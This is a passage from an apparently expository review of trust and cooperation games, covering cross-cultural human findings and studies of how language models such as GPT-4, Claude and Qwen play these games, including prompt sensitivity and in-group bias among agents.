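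Senders passed on a smaller share of their money when the stakes were higher, when the responder had an endowment, and when the experimenters paid only a random subset of participants. Responders returned a larger share when the stakes were higher or when they had an endowment, and students returned less than other people. Comparing experiments within the same country, Johnson and Mislin also found that responders returned less under the strategy method and when they played both roles. Some of these findings may not hold up. In the 84 games, responders returned a larger share when the experimenter tripled the transfer instead of doubling it, but Johnson and Mislin's later meta-analysis of 162 replications found the reverse, which Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi call puzzling.

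The wording of the instructions can also affect how people play. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi cite an experiment by Burnham and colleagues in which people trusted more when the instructions called the other player a "partner" instead of an "opponent". In another experiment, Chaudhuri and colleagues explained to participants that self-interest would lead the sender to send nothing, although both players could do better. Senders then sent more and responders returned a larger share. Using the words "trust" and "trustworthy" made no further difference.

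A human reference value for the trust game is hard to set. Senders passed on similar shares of their money in the experiment by Berg and colleagues (52%) and in Popov and Thielmann's study of Germans (55%). But responders returned about 30% of the tripled transfers in the first experiment and 48% in the second. An agent that returned 40% would be more trustworthy than the first group and less trustworthy than the second. Popov and Thielmann used the strategy method, and Berg and colleagues did not. The participants also came from different countries, and the studies were more than two decades apart. The two averages alone don't show which of these differences matters.

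### How much depends on the country

When Johnson and Mislin also adjusted for the country where each experiment took place, they could explain more of the variation in results: 68% instead of 44% for the amount sent, and 75% instead of 32% for the share returned. They attribute the increase to national culture.

The increase in the explained share after adjusting for country overstates how much countries differ. Experiments in one country may also share a laboratory, a research team or a type of student, and the adjustment includes those effects. Some of the increase would also occur by chance. The analysis of the amount sent covered 75 experiments in 20 countries, and by a rough calculation, 20 meaningless labels would have produced about 16 of the 24 percentage points. For the share returned, chance could account for about half of the 43 points, so the evidence that countries differ is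 stronger for trustworthiness (the share returned) than for trust (the amount sent).

The results for particular features of a country are similar. Responders returned about a third of a standard deviation less in countries where income inequality or ethnic diversity was one standard deviation higher. None of the features reliably predicted how much senders sent. Johnson and Mislin warn that participants may not resemble their country in these respects. Students at a prestigious university, for instance, may be less ethnically diverse than the country's population.

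Cooperation games show even less difference between countries. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation*, combined 1,506 studies from 70 societies and found little variation in average cooperation once they had allowed for differences in design. This might suggest that one human standard is enough for a benchmark. But two populations can have the same average and still respond very differently to a change of partner, as in this invented example:

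| Population | Sent to a classmate | Sent to a stranger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An experiment with equal numbers of classmates and strangers would find no difference between A and B if it reported only their average scores, but one with only strangers would make A look much less trusting than B.

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), students in 16 cities played a public goods game in which they could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Participants punished low contributors everywhere, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. Being able to punish raised contributions less in cities where this was common. This difference between cities could not have appeared in a game without punishment.

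### What goes into the amount sent

People may also send the same amount for different reasons. A simple model makes this easier to see. Let r be the return ratio that a sender expects, and let g be the value she places on a dollar in the responder's hands, compared with a dollar in her own. For each dollar sent, c is her discomfort with financial risk and b is her dislike of being cheated. Sending a dollar is then worth

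(r − 1) + g(3 − r) − c − b

The first term is the profit she expects. The second reflects her generosity, since the responder keeps 3 − r of the tripled dollar. She sends the dollar if their sum is above zero.

Suppose c and b are both 0.1. One sender expects a return ratio of 1.5 and doesn't care about the responder, so her g is 0. Another expects a return ratio of only 0.5, but her g is 0.4. Sending the dollar is worth 0.3 to each of them, so the trust game records the same choice for both, even though the first is making an investment and the second expects to lose half her money.

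Cox's dictator game distinguishes these two senders. The recipient can't send money back, so a sender can neither expect a return nor be cheated, and sending her dollar is worth 3g − 1 to her. That is −1 for the first sender and 0.2 for the second, so only the second still sends her dollar.

Comparing the dictator game with the trust game gives a correction for generosity that varies between studies. Cox's senders gave about 61% as much in the dictator game as in the trust game. According to Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, participants in Chaudhuri and Gangadharan's study gave about 31% as much ($1.35 against $4.33). The size of the correction apparently depends on who the participants are and how the dictator game works. Ashraf and colleagues gave people both games and found that the order can also matter.

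Subtracting the gift also leaves expected return, attitude to risk and dislike of betrayal mixed together. Researchers can measure expected return by asking senders how much they expect to get back. Ashraf and colleagues asked students in several countries, and the answers explained most of the variation in the amount sent. But only 36% of the students who sent anything expected to get back more than they had sent. Expectations can therefore explain why some people send more than others, even when most senders don't expect a profit.

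The evidence on attitude to risk is less clear. Houser and colleagues measured it with a choice between lotteries and found no relationship with trust. Fairley and colleagues instead told senders how many of four possible responders would return half of the money, which turned the trust game into a gamble with known odds. Choices in this version predicted how much people sent in the ordinary game. People may treat a risk that depends on someone else's decision differently from the risk of a lottery.

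To isolate betrayal, Aimone and colleagues had senders play some rounds against people and others against a computer that responded at random. In the computer rounds, another person still received the responder's earnings, so senders could be just as generous but no one could betray them. Senders trusted in 63% of these rounds and in 49% of the rounds with a human responder. Most of the difference came from men. If men in this experiment sent little, the amount would therefore make them seem to expect less from other people than they did.

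### Trust and assurance

A sender may expect a good return because she thinks the responder is honest, or because the responder would suffer for cheating her. The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi calls the first expectation trust and the second assurance, which requires no opinion of the responder's character.

Yamagishi used the distinction to explain why surveys and experiments found Americans more willing than Japanese to trust strangers, despite Japan's reputation for close and loyal relationships. On his account, many relationships in Japan are lasting and tightly connected, so people can rely on assurance and get little practice at judging strangers, while Americans change partners more often and have to learn whom to trust. Hagen and Choe give a business example of assurance in *Trust in Japanese Interfirm Relations*. They argue that cooperation between Japanese manufacturers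 and their subcontractors, which other scholars had described as trust, depends heavily on institutional and social sanctions.

The standard trust game deliberately removes assurance by having strangers play anonymously and only once. Someone who cooperates reliably with colleagues and neighbours may send very little to her partner in the game. Her low score would correctly describe how she treats an anonymous stranger, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she is generally uncooperative.

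*Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* reports an experiment in which researchers varied how likely people were to keep the same partner over 20 rounds. Participants who expected to keep their partner trusted more often, and shared more often when trusted. In Yamagishi's terms, some of this extra "trust" is probably assurance, since partners who stay together can reward and punish each other later.

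### A simulation of social mobility

*Trust, cooperation, and market formation in the U.S. and Japan* (Macy and Sato, 2002) uses a computer simulation to test whether mobility could produce the difference between the two countries. The simulation has 1,000 simple agents in neighbourhoods of 10 to 100. In each round, an agent looks for a partner in its own neighbourhood or in an open market, then decides whether to deal and whether to cheat.

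In the model described in *A Replication That Failed* (Will and Hegselmann, 2008), two honest partners earn 0.7 each, and an agent that cheats an honest partner earns 1.0. The cheated agent gets −0.5, and an agent that refuses to deal gets −0.2. The model reduces the first two payoffs when agents choose from a small pool of partners. In a neighbourhood of 100, the reduction is about 0.9, so each partner in an honest deal gets roughly −0.2. In a market that everyone has joined, each gets the full 0.7.

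The market is attractive only to agents that can recognise an honest stranger, and they have to rely on signals that are sometimes wrong. The agents adjust their behaviour after each payoff and copy successful neighbours. When few agents moved between neighbourhoods, they dealt with neighbours and distrusted outsiders. With moderate mobility, they learned to read the signals and began to trade with strangers. With very high mobility, so few agents were trustworthy that reading the signals was no longer worth the effort.

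This result led to a long dispute. Will and Hegselmann rebuilt the model from its published description and found that trust rose with mobility but did not collapse when mobility was very high. Macy and Sato (2008), in *Reply to Will and Hegselmann*, answered that a steady rise supported their explanation of the difference between the countries even better. They also said their simulations were only "existence proofs", showing that mobility could have this effect under certain conditions.

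Will (2009), in *Resolving a Replication That Failed*, then found an odd assumption in the original code, that agents who had just moved did not learn from their first round in a new neighbourhood. When he removed this assumption, mobility no longer affected trust in strangers. Macy and Sato accepted the change but halved the agents' learning speed. Trust in strangers then nearly doubled as the mobility rate rose from 0 to 0.2, and fell again at higher rates.

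The idea is still possible, but the simulation provides very little evidence for it. The effect of mobility disappears at one learning speed and returns at another, and neither speed is based on measurements of real people. Evidence from actual populations is more useful, though modest so far. *Residential mobility and psychological transformation in China* concludes that moving home shifts people's trust from personal relationships towards institutions, but reports mixed results from its first study.

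### Does the trust game favour Western populations?

If the standard game removes assurance, it may put some populations at a disadvantage. In *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, Lin and Gelfand make a broad argument of this kind. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They point out that surveys and games mostly measure trust in unspecified strangers, with no information about the situation. They argue that trust takes this form in Western societies, and that societies that build trust through relationships get low scores because the tests do not measure trust within those relationships.

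The data from these games also come largely from the West. Lin and Gelfand report that over 68% of the studies in one meta-analysis of trust games used samples from North America or Europe, which together have 17% of the world's population. In the same meta-analysis, people in African countries sent less than people in North America.

To test their argument, Lin and Gelfand compared trust in five international data sets with several features of each society. Across the five, trust was higher in countries culturally more similar to the United States, but the correlation was small (0.16). Trust correlated more strongly with the quality of institutions and with individualism (0.37 each). Education had no reliable relationship with trust.

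The results for the trust game alone, which covered 35 countries, were weaker. The correlation with similarity to the United States was 0.21 on one measure and −0.01 on the other, and the correlations with institutions and individualism were both 0.29. None of these was statistically significant. The survey question about whether "most people can be trusted" had much higher correlations with institutions and individualism, 0.70 and 0.68. Lin and Gelfand's case is therefore much stronger for the survey question than for the trust game.

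A correlation between scores and Western features does not show that a test is biased. If courts work well and cheats usually face consequences, people may have good reason to trust strangers more, and an unbiased test would produce the same correlation. To show bias, researchers would have to find that equally trusting people in two populations get different scores.

But Lin and Gelfand are right about the label. A game with anonymous strangers measures trust in anonymous strangers, and calling the result "trust" can lead people to conclude that a whole population lacks it. Because the partner is always a stranger, a country's score also doesn't show how its people would treat a different partner.

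### Conditional profiles

One number can't describe someone who trusts her neighbours and distrusts strangers. A better description is a conditional profile, a stable pattern of how behaviour changes with the partner, the stakes and the setting. We can write this as

amount sent = f(partner, stakes, setting)

The profile is the whole function f, and a trust-game score is its value at one point. Someone can therefore send 70% in one experiment and 30% in another without their profile changing. In the invented example above, population A does this when the partner changes.

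Different populations may also follow the same rule and still behave differently because they live in different conditions. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* compared people in the United States and Japan. In both countries, participants who thought that others could easily find new partners were more inclined to return cooperation and less inclined to punish defection. People in the United States typically report more opportunities to form new relationships than people in Japan, so the two groups may act differently on average.

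An experiment with Maasai participants by Cronk, described by Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, shows how the effect of a game's framing can depend on culture. Half the participants played an ordinary trust game. Cronk told the other half that it was an osotua game, using the Maasai word for a lasting bond that begins when one person asks for help out of genuine need and another gives it freely. In the osotua games, senders sent less and responders returned less. The more a sender sent, the smaller the share he got back, which was not the case in the ordinary games.

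The word osotua probably led the Maasai players to stop treating the transfer as an investment, since an osotua gift answers a need and does not call for a profit in return. A researcher looking only at the numbers might instead conclude that the word had made them less trusting and less trustworthy. The players were responding to their surroundings, but in a way they had learned long before the experiment and that other Maasai would understand.

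A disposition can be both stable and culturally learned. People learn their first language from those around them, for example, and keep it for life. Finding a stable disposition therefore doesn't show where it came from. Rand told the Yale Daily News that the 2014 study did not address how much of the cooperative phenotype comes from people's genes and how much from their environment. Adam Smith argued for the environment in 1763. According to Will and Hegselmann, he considered the Dutch more faithful to their word than the English, and the English more so than the Scots. He attributed this not to national character but to experience of commerce, which teaches people that cheating is against their interests.

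Some learning is specific to particular partners. Choi and Storr had people trade in a laboratory market and then play the trust game with the same partners. When the market had let them get to know one another, they trusted partners who had mostly kept their agreements more than partners who had mostly broken them. In a more impersonal market, past dealings made no difference to trust. The trust people showed after personal dealings was a reaction to their partner's record, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger.

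### Telling a profile from a reaction to the test

The most direct evidence for a conditional profile would come from retesting the same people months later with the same set of partners and stakes. Both the averages and the differences between conditions should recur. If members of population A sent 70% to classmates and 30% to strangers the first time, and 68% and 33% the second time, the pattern would look stable. If they sent 45% and 55% on the retest, the average would still be 50%, but the first pattern would probably have been a reaction to something in the test.

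The order of individuals matters here too, and it is harder to establish for a difference than for an average. Suppose that both amounts have a test-retest correlation of 0.7, vary equally between people and correlate with each other at 0.5. The reliability of the difference between them is then

(0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

This reliability is too low to draw strong conclusions about any individual. If each person made each choice four times and the errors were independent, it would rise to about 0.73. In most trust experiments, participants make only one decision per condition or are assigned to only one condition. These experiments can show that a population responds to social distance on average, but not that each person has a stable way of responding to it.

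Researchers could also test this by changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the questions or the name of the currency. If the scores reflect a stable disposition, they should survive these changes, which a mere reaction to the test often would not. But researchers can't always tell in advance which details matter. The word "osotua" would have looked like an arbitrary label to someone who had never heard of it. Researchers should therefore ask people from the population what the instructions mean to them before treating a change in behaviour as noise.

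The pattern should also appear outside the laboratory. A sender who favours classmates in the game, for example, should be more willing to lend money to them than to strangers. Otherwise, her choices in the game may only reflect what she thought the experimenter wanted to see.

To show that people learned a profile from their culture, researchers would need to follow people who move from one population to another. If newcomers slowly came to respond to a change of partner as their new neighbours do, and those who had moved as children did so more completely, learning would explain the profile much better than an inborn difference would. A change within the first few days would look more like an adjustment to local partners and incentives.

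## How do language models score, and how stable are their scores?

Some language models cooperate in nearly every round of these games and others in almost none, with the human average somewhere in between. Their scores are not very stable. A model's successor may play quite differently, and so may the same model after a small change in the instructions.

### Putting a game to a language model

The prompt gives the model the rules, a role such as sender, and the answers it may give, for example "A" or "B", or a number of dollars. A program reads the reply and calculates the payoffs. The model normally retains no information between requests, so in a game with several rounds the program adds the earlier choices to each new prompt.

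A language model's replies are partly random. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary, and researchers usually set it high enough that the same prompt can produce different choices. They then repeat the prompt many times and report an average. A hundred replies from one model are more like a hundred decisions by one person than one decision each by a hundred people. More replies give a more precise score for that model and prompt, but they don't show how the score would change with another model or wording.

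In *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, Johnson and Obradovich (2022) tried to give the payoffs real consequences. They played a simple trust game with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. If the model answered "B", Johnson would buy a fixed number of tokens, the units in which OpenAI charged for its models. If it answered "A", he could buy any number from zero to three times that amount, so "A" meant trusting him. The fixed purchase ranged from $5.30 to $16.20, and he paid with his own money. In a comparison condition, the prompt described the payoffs as hypothetical.

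The model chose to trust in 103 of 110 games with real purchases and in 26 of 110 hypothetical ones. When the outcome of "A", the trusting choice, depended on chance instead of a person, the model chose it in none of the games with real purchases and in 10 of the hypothetical ones, so it was not simply drawn to uncertainty or to the letter "A". But the gap in the trust game was much smaller in a second experiment with more uniform wording, where the model trusted in 77 games with purchases and 45 without. The size of the purchase made no detectable difference in either experiment.

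These experiments are weak evidence that the model wanted the tokens. Johnson made the purchases after the games, and the money went to OpenAI, so the model could only react to a sentence promising the tokens. The experiments do show that such a sentence can change a score considerably.

### GPT-4 and the human results

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic comparison of language models with people in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* They tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and weaker models from 2022 and 2023, including several sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna. To imitate a varied group of participants, they had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. The models played as these characters and wrote out their beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding.

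The first two of the six games were the trust game and Cox's dictator game with a tripled gift. In the next two, the sender faced a known probability of a good outcome, which depended on a person in one game and on chance in the other. The fifth compared trusting a person with taking a gamble at the same odds, and the sixth was a trust game played over several rounds.

| Measure | People | GPT-4 |
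|---|---|---|
| Amount sent in the trust game, out of $10 | $6.0 | $6.9 |
| Amount given when no return is possible | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Share trusting a person at 46% odds | 54% | 72% |
| Share taking a gamble at 46% odds | 29% | 21% |

Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 behaved much like humans and that the smaller models resembled them less. The directions of the effects support this conclusion. GPT-4 sent more when the partner could return something, trusted more often as the odds improved, and preferred relying on a person to gambling. In the repeated game, the ratio between the amounts sent and returned stayed mostly stable across rounds in 14 of 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents, as it generally did among people.

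The sizes of the effects are less convincing. If the dictator gift measures generosity, as Cox proposed, the possibility of a return accounts for $2.4 of the $6.0 that people sent, but only $0.6 of GPT-4's $6.9. Less of what GPT-4 sent therefore looks like trust, even though it sent more in total, and a comparison of the trust-game averages alone would miss this. Even the $0.6 was only just significant (P = .05, one-tailed test).

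Xie and colleagues took their human figures from four earlier experiments instead of recruiting participants: Cox's for the trust and dictator games, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's for the games with known odds, Fetchenhauer and Dunning's for the gamble, and one by Cochard and colleagues for the repeated game. The human comparison group therefore depends on the game, and none of the groups corresponds to the 53 invented personas. The five personas printed in the paper live in New York, Miami, Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

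A close match would show that GPT-4, playing these characters, can reproduce the averages of those experiments. That could be useful for planning a study with similar participants, but it is not evidence about people in general. The experiments were published long before GPT-4, and the prompts follow their designs closely, so the model may have reproduced results from its training data.

### Differences between developers and generations

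Newer models differ from one another much more in cooperation than in competitive skill. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games, trust games, auctions, bargaining, and coordination games, in which players do best by matching each other's choices. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number in advance. The options had neutral labels such as "J" and "F", which changed at random between games, so that the wording would not influence the models' choices.

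The models were fairly similar in the competitive and coordination games, with coordination rates between 62% and 85% and a competitiveness index between 0.28 and 0.38. Cooperation and trust varied more. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's largest model in early 2026. An index of trust ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Affonso, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation and trust than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

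A developer's models can still change quickly. The table follows one product line at each of two companies.

| Model | Year of release | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o Mini | 2024 | 50.3% |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 38.5% |
| OpenAI GPT-5 Mini | 2025 | 6.3% |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | 8.3% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 28.5% |
| Google Gemini 3 Flash | 2025 | 56.8% |

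Cooperation also fell in OpenAI's even smaller Nano models, from 15.1% in the GPT-4.1 generation to 1.5% in the GPT-5 generation. The decline does not apply to all of OpenAI's models, since the larger GPT-5.4, from 2026, cooperated 48.4% of the time. By the paper's own figures, defection rose from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini, slightly less than double. The paper therefore exaggerates the practical effect when it warns that a company upgrading from one to the other would find the new model defecting 33 times more often. The change is still very large for anyone who chose GPT-4o Mini because it cooperated.

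The extremes of the whole comparison are not like for like. Sixteen mostly small models played all the others in that group, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. The nine most capable models, including Claude Opus 4.6, faced only fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, with one trial each. (The reported trial counts for the two groups also add up to about 57,900, against a stated total of 51,906, so some planned games are probably missing.)

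The opponents matter because many models respond to what the other player does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. If an opponent cooperates in a share p of the rounds, the model's cooperation rate, leaving aside the first round, will be roughly

0.928p + 0.045(1 − p)

This gives about 71% against an opponent that cooperates 75% of the time and about 27% against one that cooperates 25% of the time. The same strategy can therefore score high or low depending on the opponent.

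Models still differ when their opponents are comparable. GPT-5 Nano and all the models in the table above belong to the group of sixteen, so rates within that group run from 1.5% to 56.8%. The differences look smaller among the most capable models, with GPT-5.4 at 48.4%, Gemini 3 Pro at 56.2% and four Claude models between 69.0% and 71.5%.

Models with similar averages can also behave differently over time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100% and still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of them. Affonso interprets Claude's behaviour as cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that the model may not have applied backward induction.

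For this reason, the last-round figures are a better human comparison than the paper's other figure, an average of 37% in prisoner's dilemmas people played only once. The models knew they would meet the same opponent ten times, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate early.

The newest models in the comparison were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026. Their developers have since released newer models, and how much scores changed between earlier generations suggests that these results don't predict the newer models' scores well.

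### Cooperation that ignores the payoffs

If a model cooperates because it trusts its partner, it should cooperate less when the payoffs make trusting less worthwhile. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and compared the model with 112 people who had made the same decisions in an earlier experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger. The games included a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move, and a trust game in which each player has only two options. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and the study presented each set to the model 50 times.

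They also tested o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models from early 2025 that work through a problem before answering.

| Choice | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Cooperates after the partner has cooperated | 31% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Cooperates after the partner has defected | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Trusts, as sender | 44% | 97% | 0% | 1% |
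| Returns money, as responder | 33% | 95% | 0% | 0% |

People adjusted to the payoffs much more than GPT-4o did. In the least attractive trust game, a sender could keep 30 points or risk them, ending up with 50 if the responder returned money and 10 if not. Only 18% of people took the risk, while GPT-4o took it in 98% of cases. In the most attractive game, the two possible outcomes of the risk were 70 and 20 points. There, 62% of people took it, and GPT-4o did in 100% of cases.

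Lu and colleagues count this as a failure to respond to incentives, but as far as the sender is concerned, it may not be one. Let P be what the sender can keep, R what she gets if the responder returns money, and S what she gets if he doesn't. If she cares only about her own points, trusting pays when the chance of a return is above

(P − S) / (R − S)

Trusting is the better bet when the chance of a return is above 50% in the least attractive game and above 20% in the most attractive one. GPT-4o estimated that chance at 60% and 66%, respectively, so trusting was the better bet in both games. People's average estimates were 19% and 42%, which made trusting the better bet only in the most attractive game. Testing whether GPT-4o's trust depends on the payoffs would require games in which trusting is a bad bet by the model's own estimate.

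GPT-4o's behaviour as responder is harder to reconcile with self-interest, because returning money always left the responder with fewer points. When the loss fell from 40 points in one game to 10 in another, the share of people who returned money rose from 18% to 51%, while GPT-4o's rate rose from 88% to 100%. A strong aversion to ending up ahead of the partner could explain this. In the preference model that Lu and colleagues fitted to the choices, each point of advantage over the partner reduces the value of an outcome by an estimated 0.61 points for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. In one game, the responder could keep 90 points and leave the sender with 10, or give both players 50. Ignoring the smaller terms in the fitted model, keeping 90 is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, to GPT-4o, which is less than the 50 it gets from the equal split. For an average person, keeping 90 is worth about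 71.

Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4o's behavior under the original instructions for human participants. With those instructions, it cooperated in 95% of cases even after its partner had defected, compared with 2% under a prompt the researchers had adapted for the model. A second player who cooperates after a defection gives up between 5 and 20 points and falls further behind a partner who has just treated her badly. Her cooperation can't express trust either, since the partner has no move left to make.

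GPT-4o also kept returning money in 97% of trust games when the researchers' prompt described it as purely self-interested. They suspect it was following a fixed rule, roughly "cooperate when possible". That seems the most likely explanation, although the two versions of the instructions evidently led it to follow different rules for dealing with a defector.

A very high cooperation rate is hard to interpret as trust. To detect trust, an experimenter has to change the risk or what the player expects of the partner, and see whether the player's choice changes. An agent that nearly always cooperates gives the same result whether it has a high opinion of its partner, wants to be generous, or has learned from its training as a helpful assistant to pick the friendlier option. A score near zero is also ambiguous. o3-mini expected only 3% of responders to return money, which is reason enough not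 to send any, but it also almost never returned money itself.

### Averages and distributions

Most comparisons with people use averages, and quite different behaviour can produce the same average. Suppose ten people and two models each make ten transfers in a trust game, with $10 to spend each time:

| Player | Ten transfers, in dollars | Average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 | 5.0 |
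| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 3, 6, 6, 6, 6, 9, 10, 10 | 5.8 |

Model A matches the human average exactly, and Model B's average is $0.80 too high. But four of the ten people sent either nothing or everything, and Model A never does either. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is the average amount by which the transfers would have to change to turn one set into the other. Pairing the transfers in order of size gives a distance of $2.60 for Model A and $0.80 for Model B, so Model B is better for predicting what responders will receive.

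*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, August 2026) uses this distance in a benchmark called SILICA. It covers twelve small models, all from 2025 or earlier, that anyone can download and run, so the results do not show how the largest commercial models behave. Despite the paper's title, only one of its games has a full human distribution to compare with. The others use an average, a range or a known pattern.

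The exception is the 11–20 game. Two players each ask for a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive that number. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other gets 20 extra. The most common human choice is 17. The largest model, Qwen3-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest to the human distribution, with a distance of about 0.6 points per choice. The distance for Qwen3-4B, the smallest Qwen3 model tested, was 5.7 points.

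A close match to human play in one game did not carry over to others. In the first round of a public goods game, people contribute about half their money, but Qwen3-32B contributed 15%. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, but Qwen3-32B cooperated 95% of the time, and none of the twelve models fell within the human range. Qwen3-4B never cooperated, while the next larger model in the family, Qwen3-8B, always did.

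Eight of the eleven models with enough data for the public goods game started close to the human level, so a benchmark that used only the first round would have made most of these models look human. By the tenth round, people's contributions have typically fallen to about 15%, and no model was close to that. Seven models contributed more than at the start, three contributed the same, and one contributed less. The game itself did not prevent a decline, since a simple program that contributes more or less according to what others give reproduced the human pattern, falling from 48% to 7%.

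Even if a model's replies matched the distribution of human choices exactly, they would vary for a different reason. Human choices vary partly because of lasting differences between people, so those who send nothing today will tend to send little next month. A model's replies to one prompt vary because of random sampling, so the spread doesn't reflect a mix of stingy and generous individuals.

The human data behind the benchmark are also narrow. Bin Tareaf notes that the experiments mostly used university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that doesn't match their results might still resemble people elsewhere.

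### Remembered results and small changes in presentation

A model can also match human results because descriptions of the experiments were in its training data. To check for this, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour no longer made sense. One version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma rewarded cooperation more than defection in every round, including the last. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game because they have a reason to, but the model had no such reason in this version, so it was probably reproducing a pattern it had learned.

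Another test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, but in this version it gave the responder 40 points, so the responder should have rejected any smaller offer. Only one of the twelve models, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only one trained specifically for reasoning, used the correct cutoff. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10 points. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of 30 or less, close to people's usual cutoff in the ordinary game, but accepted 33 and 37.

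The benchmark also includes changes that should not matter, such as presenting the history of the game in sentences instead of a table. Most of them had little effect, with significant changes in 8 of 71 comparisons, but some of the exceptions were large. Reversing the order of the two options lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points.

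Changes to prompt content had an effect more often, in 56 of 111 comparisons. This sensitivity is easier to justify, since a model told to play a selfish character should cooperate less. But Qwen3-8B's cooperation fell by 99 points when it was told to reason step by step before answering, an instruction many researchers would consider neutral.

Researchers can randomise the order of the options, as Affonso did, so that the order does not bias the average. But if a model cooperates 85% of the time with one order and 27% with the other, the average of 56% does not describe its behaviour under either order. Affonso also planned to test the effect of changing the whole story around a game, but did not run that test on a large scale. It is therefore still unclear how much of the difference between developers would remain if the wording changed.

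## Do language models respond to a partner's group as people do?

Many language models treat a partner better when the prompt gives both the same group label, even a meaningless one. The label has no effect on some of the newest models. For most of the others, its effect depends heavily on whether being generous means giving something up and on what the model has been shown of the groups' behavior. Researchers have called this bias "human-like", but they base the claim mostly on its resemblance to psychological theory, and people vary in how they respond to such labels.

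### Arbitrary labels

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) put 20 agents in a simulated social environment for 500 turns. Half belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and picked one of six actions, such as paying a compliment, cooperating, criticising or staying neutral. Lee repeated the simulation with six small open models.

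When the prompt displayed both agents' labels, all six models chose friendlier actions towards their own group. The effect was strongest in Qwen3-8B, which complimented insiders 14.6 percentage points more often than outsiders and cooperated with insiders 15.8 points more often. Outsiders mostly got a neutral acknowledgement instead, and no model became more critical overall. When the prompt hid the partner's label, the difference disappeared.

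Lee compares this with the finding that people discriminate by a category only when something brings it to mind. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a model that doesn't know its partner's group can't treat the two groups differently, which made the hidden-label result nearly inevitable. The result is a useful check on the simulation but provides little evidence about psychology.

Lee also reports a gap in "trust" between insiders and outsiders of 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores come from the simulation's rules. For example, a compliment adds 0.15 to both agents' trust in each other. The same choices would have produced a larger or smaller gap under different rules, so the choices are better evidence of how the models behave.

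Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether it matters who the outsiders are. They divided 64 agents into two groups and had each agent allocate points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. Columns towards one end favoured one recipient at the other's expense, and the middle columns were neutral. The researchers used three kinds of table, which differed in how much an outsider lost for each point an insider gained.

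When both groups consisted of agents, the allocators favoured their own group in all three kinds of table. When the prompt described the other group as entirely human, the bias disappeared and the choices returned to the middle. Wang and colleagues think the models absorbed group bias from human text, and that a separate norm of treating humans well suppresses it.

That may be right, but describing the outsiders as human also makes an arbitrary label meaningful. An assistant dealing with people may split evenly because that is the obvious answer, whether or not it has a bias to suppress. A condition with two human recipients, one from each group, would help distinguish these explanations.

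*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when models could follow the majority opinion of a group. They followed outsiders less, even when the groups were just called "Blue" and "Green", but they did not discount a human majority. The paper suggests that models may already assume unlabelled peers are human, so labelling them as human makes no difference.

An agent may know which company made its partner's model, and models from the same family may also write alike. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore includes mislabelled agents and neutral labels to separate the effect of a family's name from the effect of its writing style.

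### When generosity has a price

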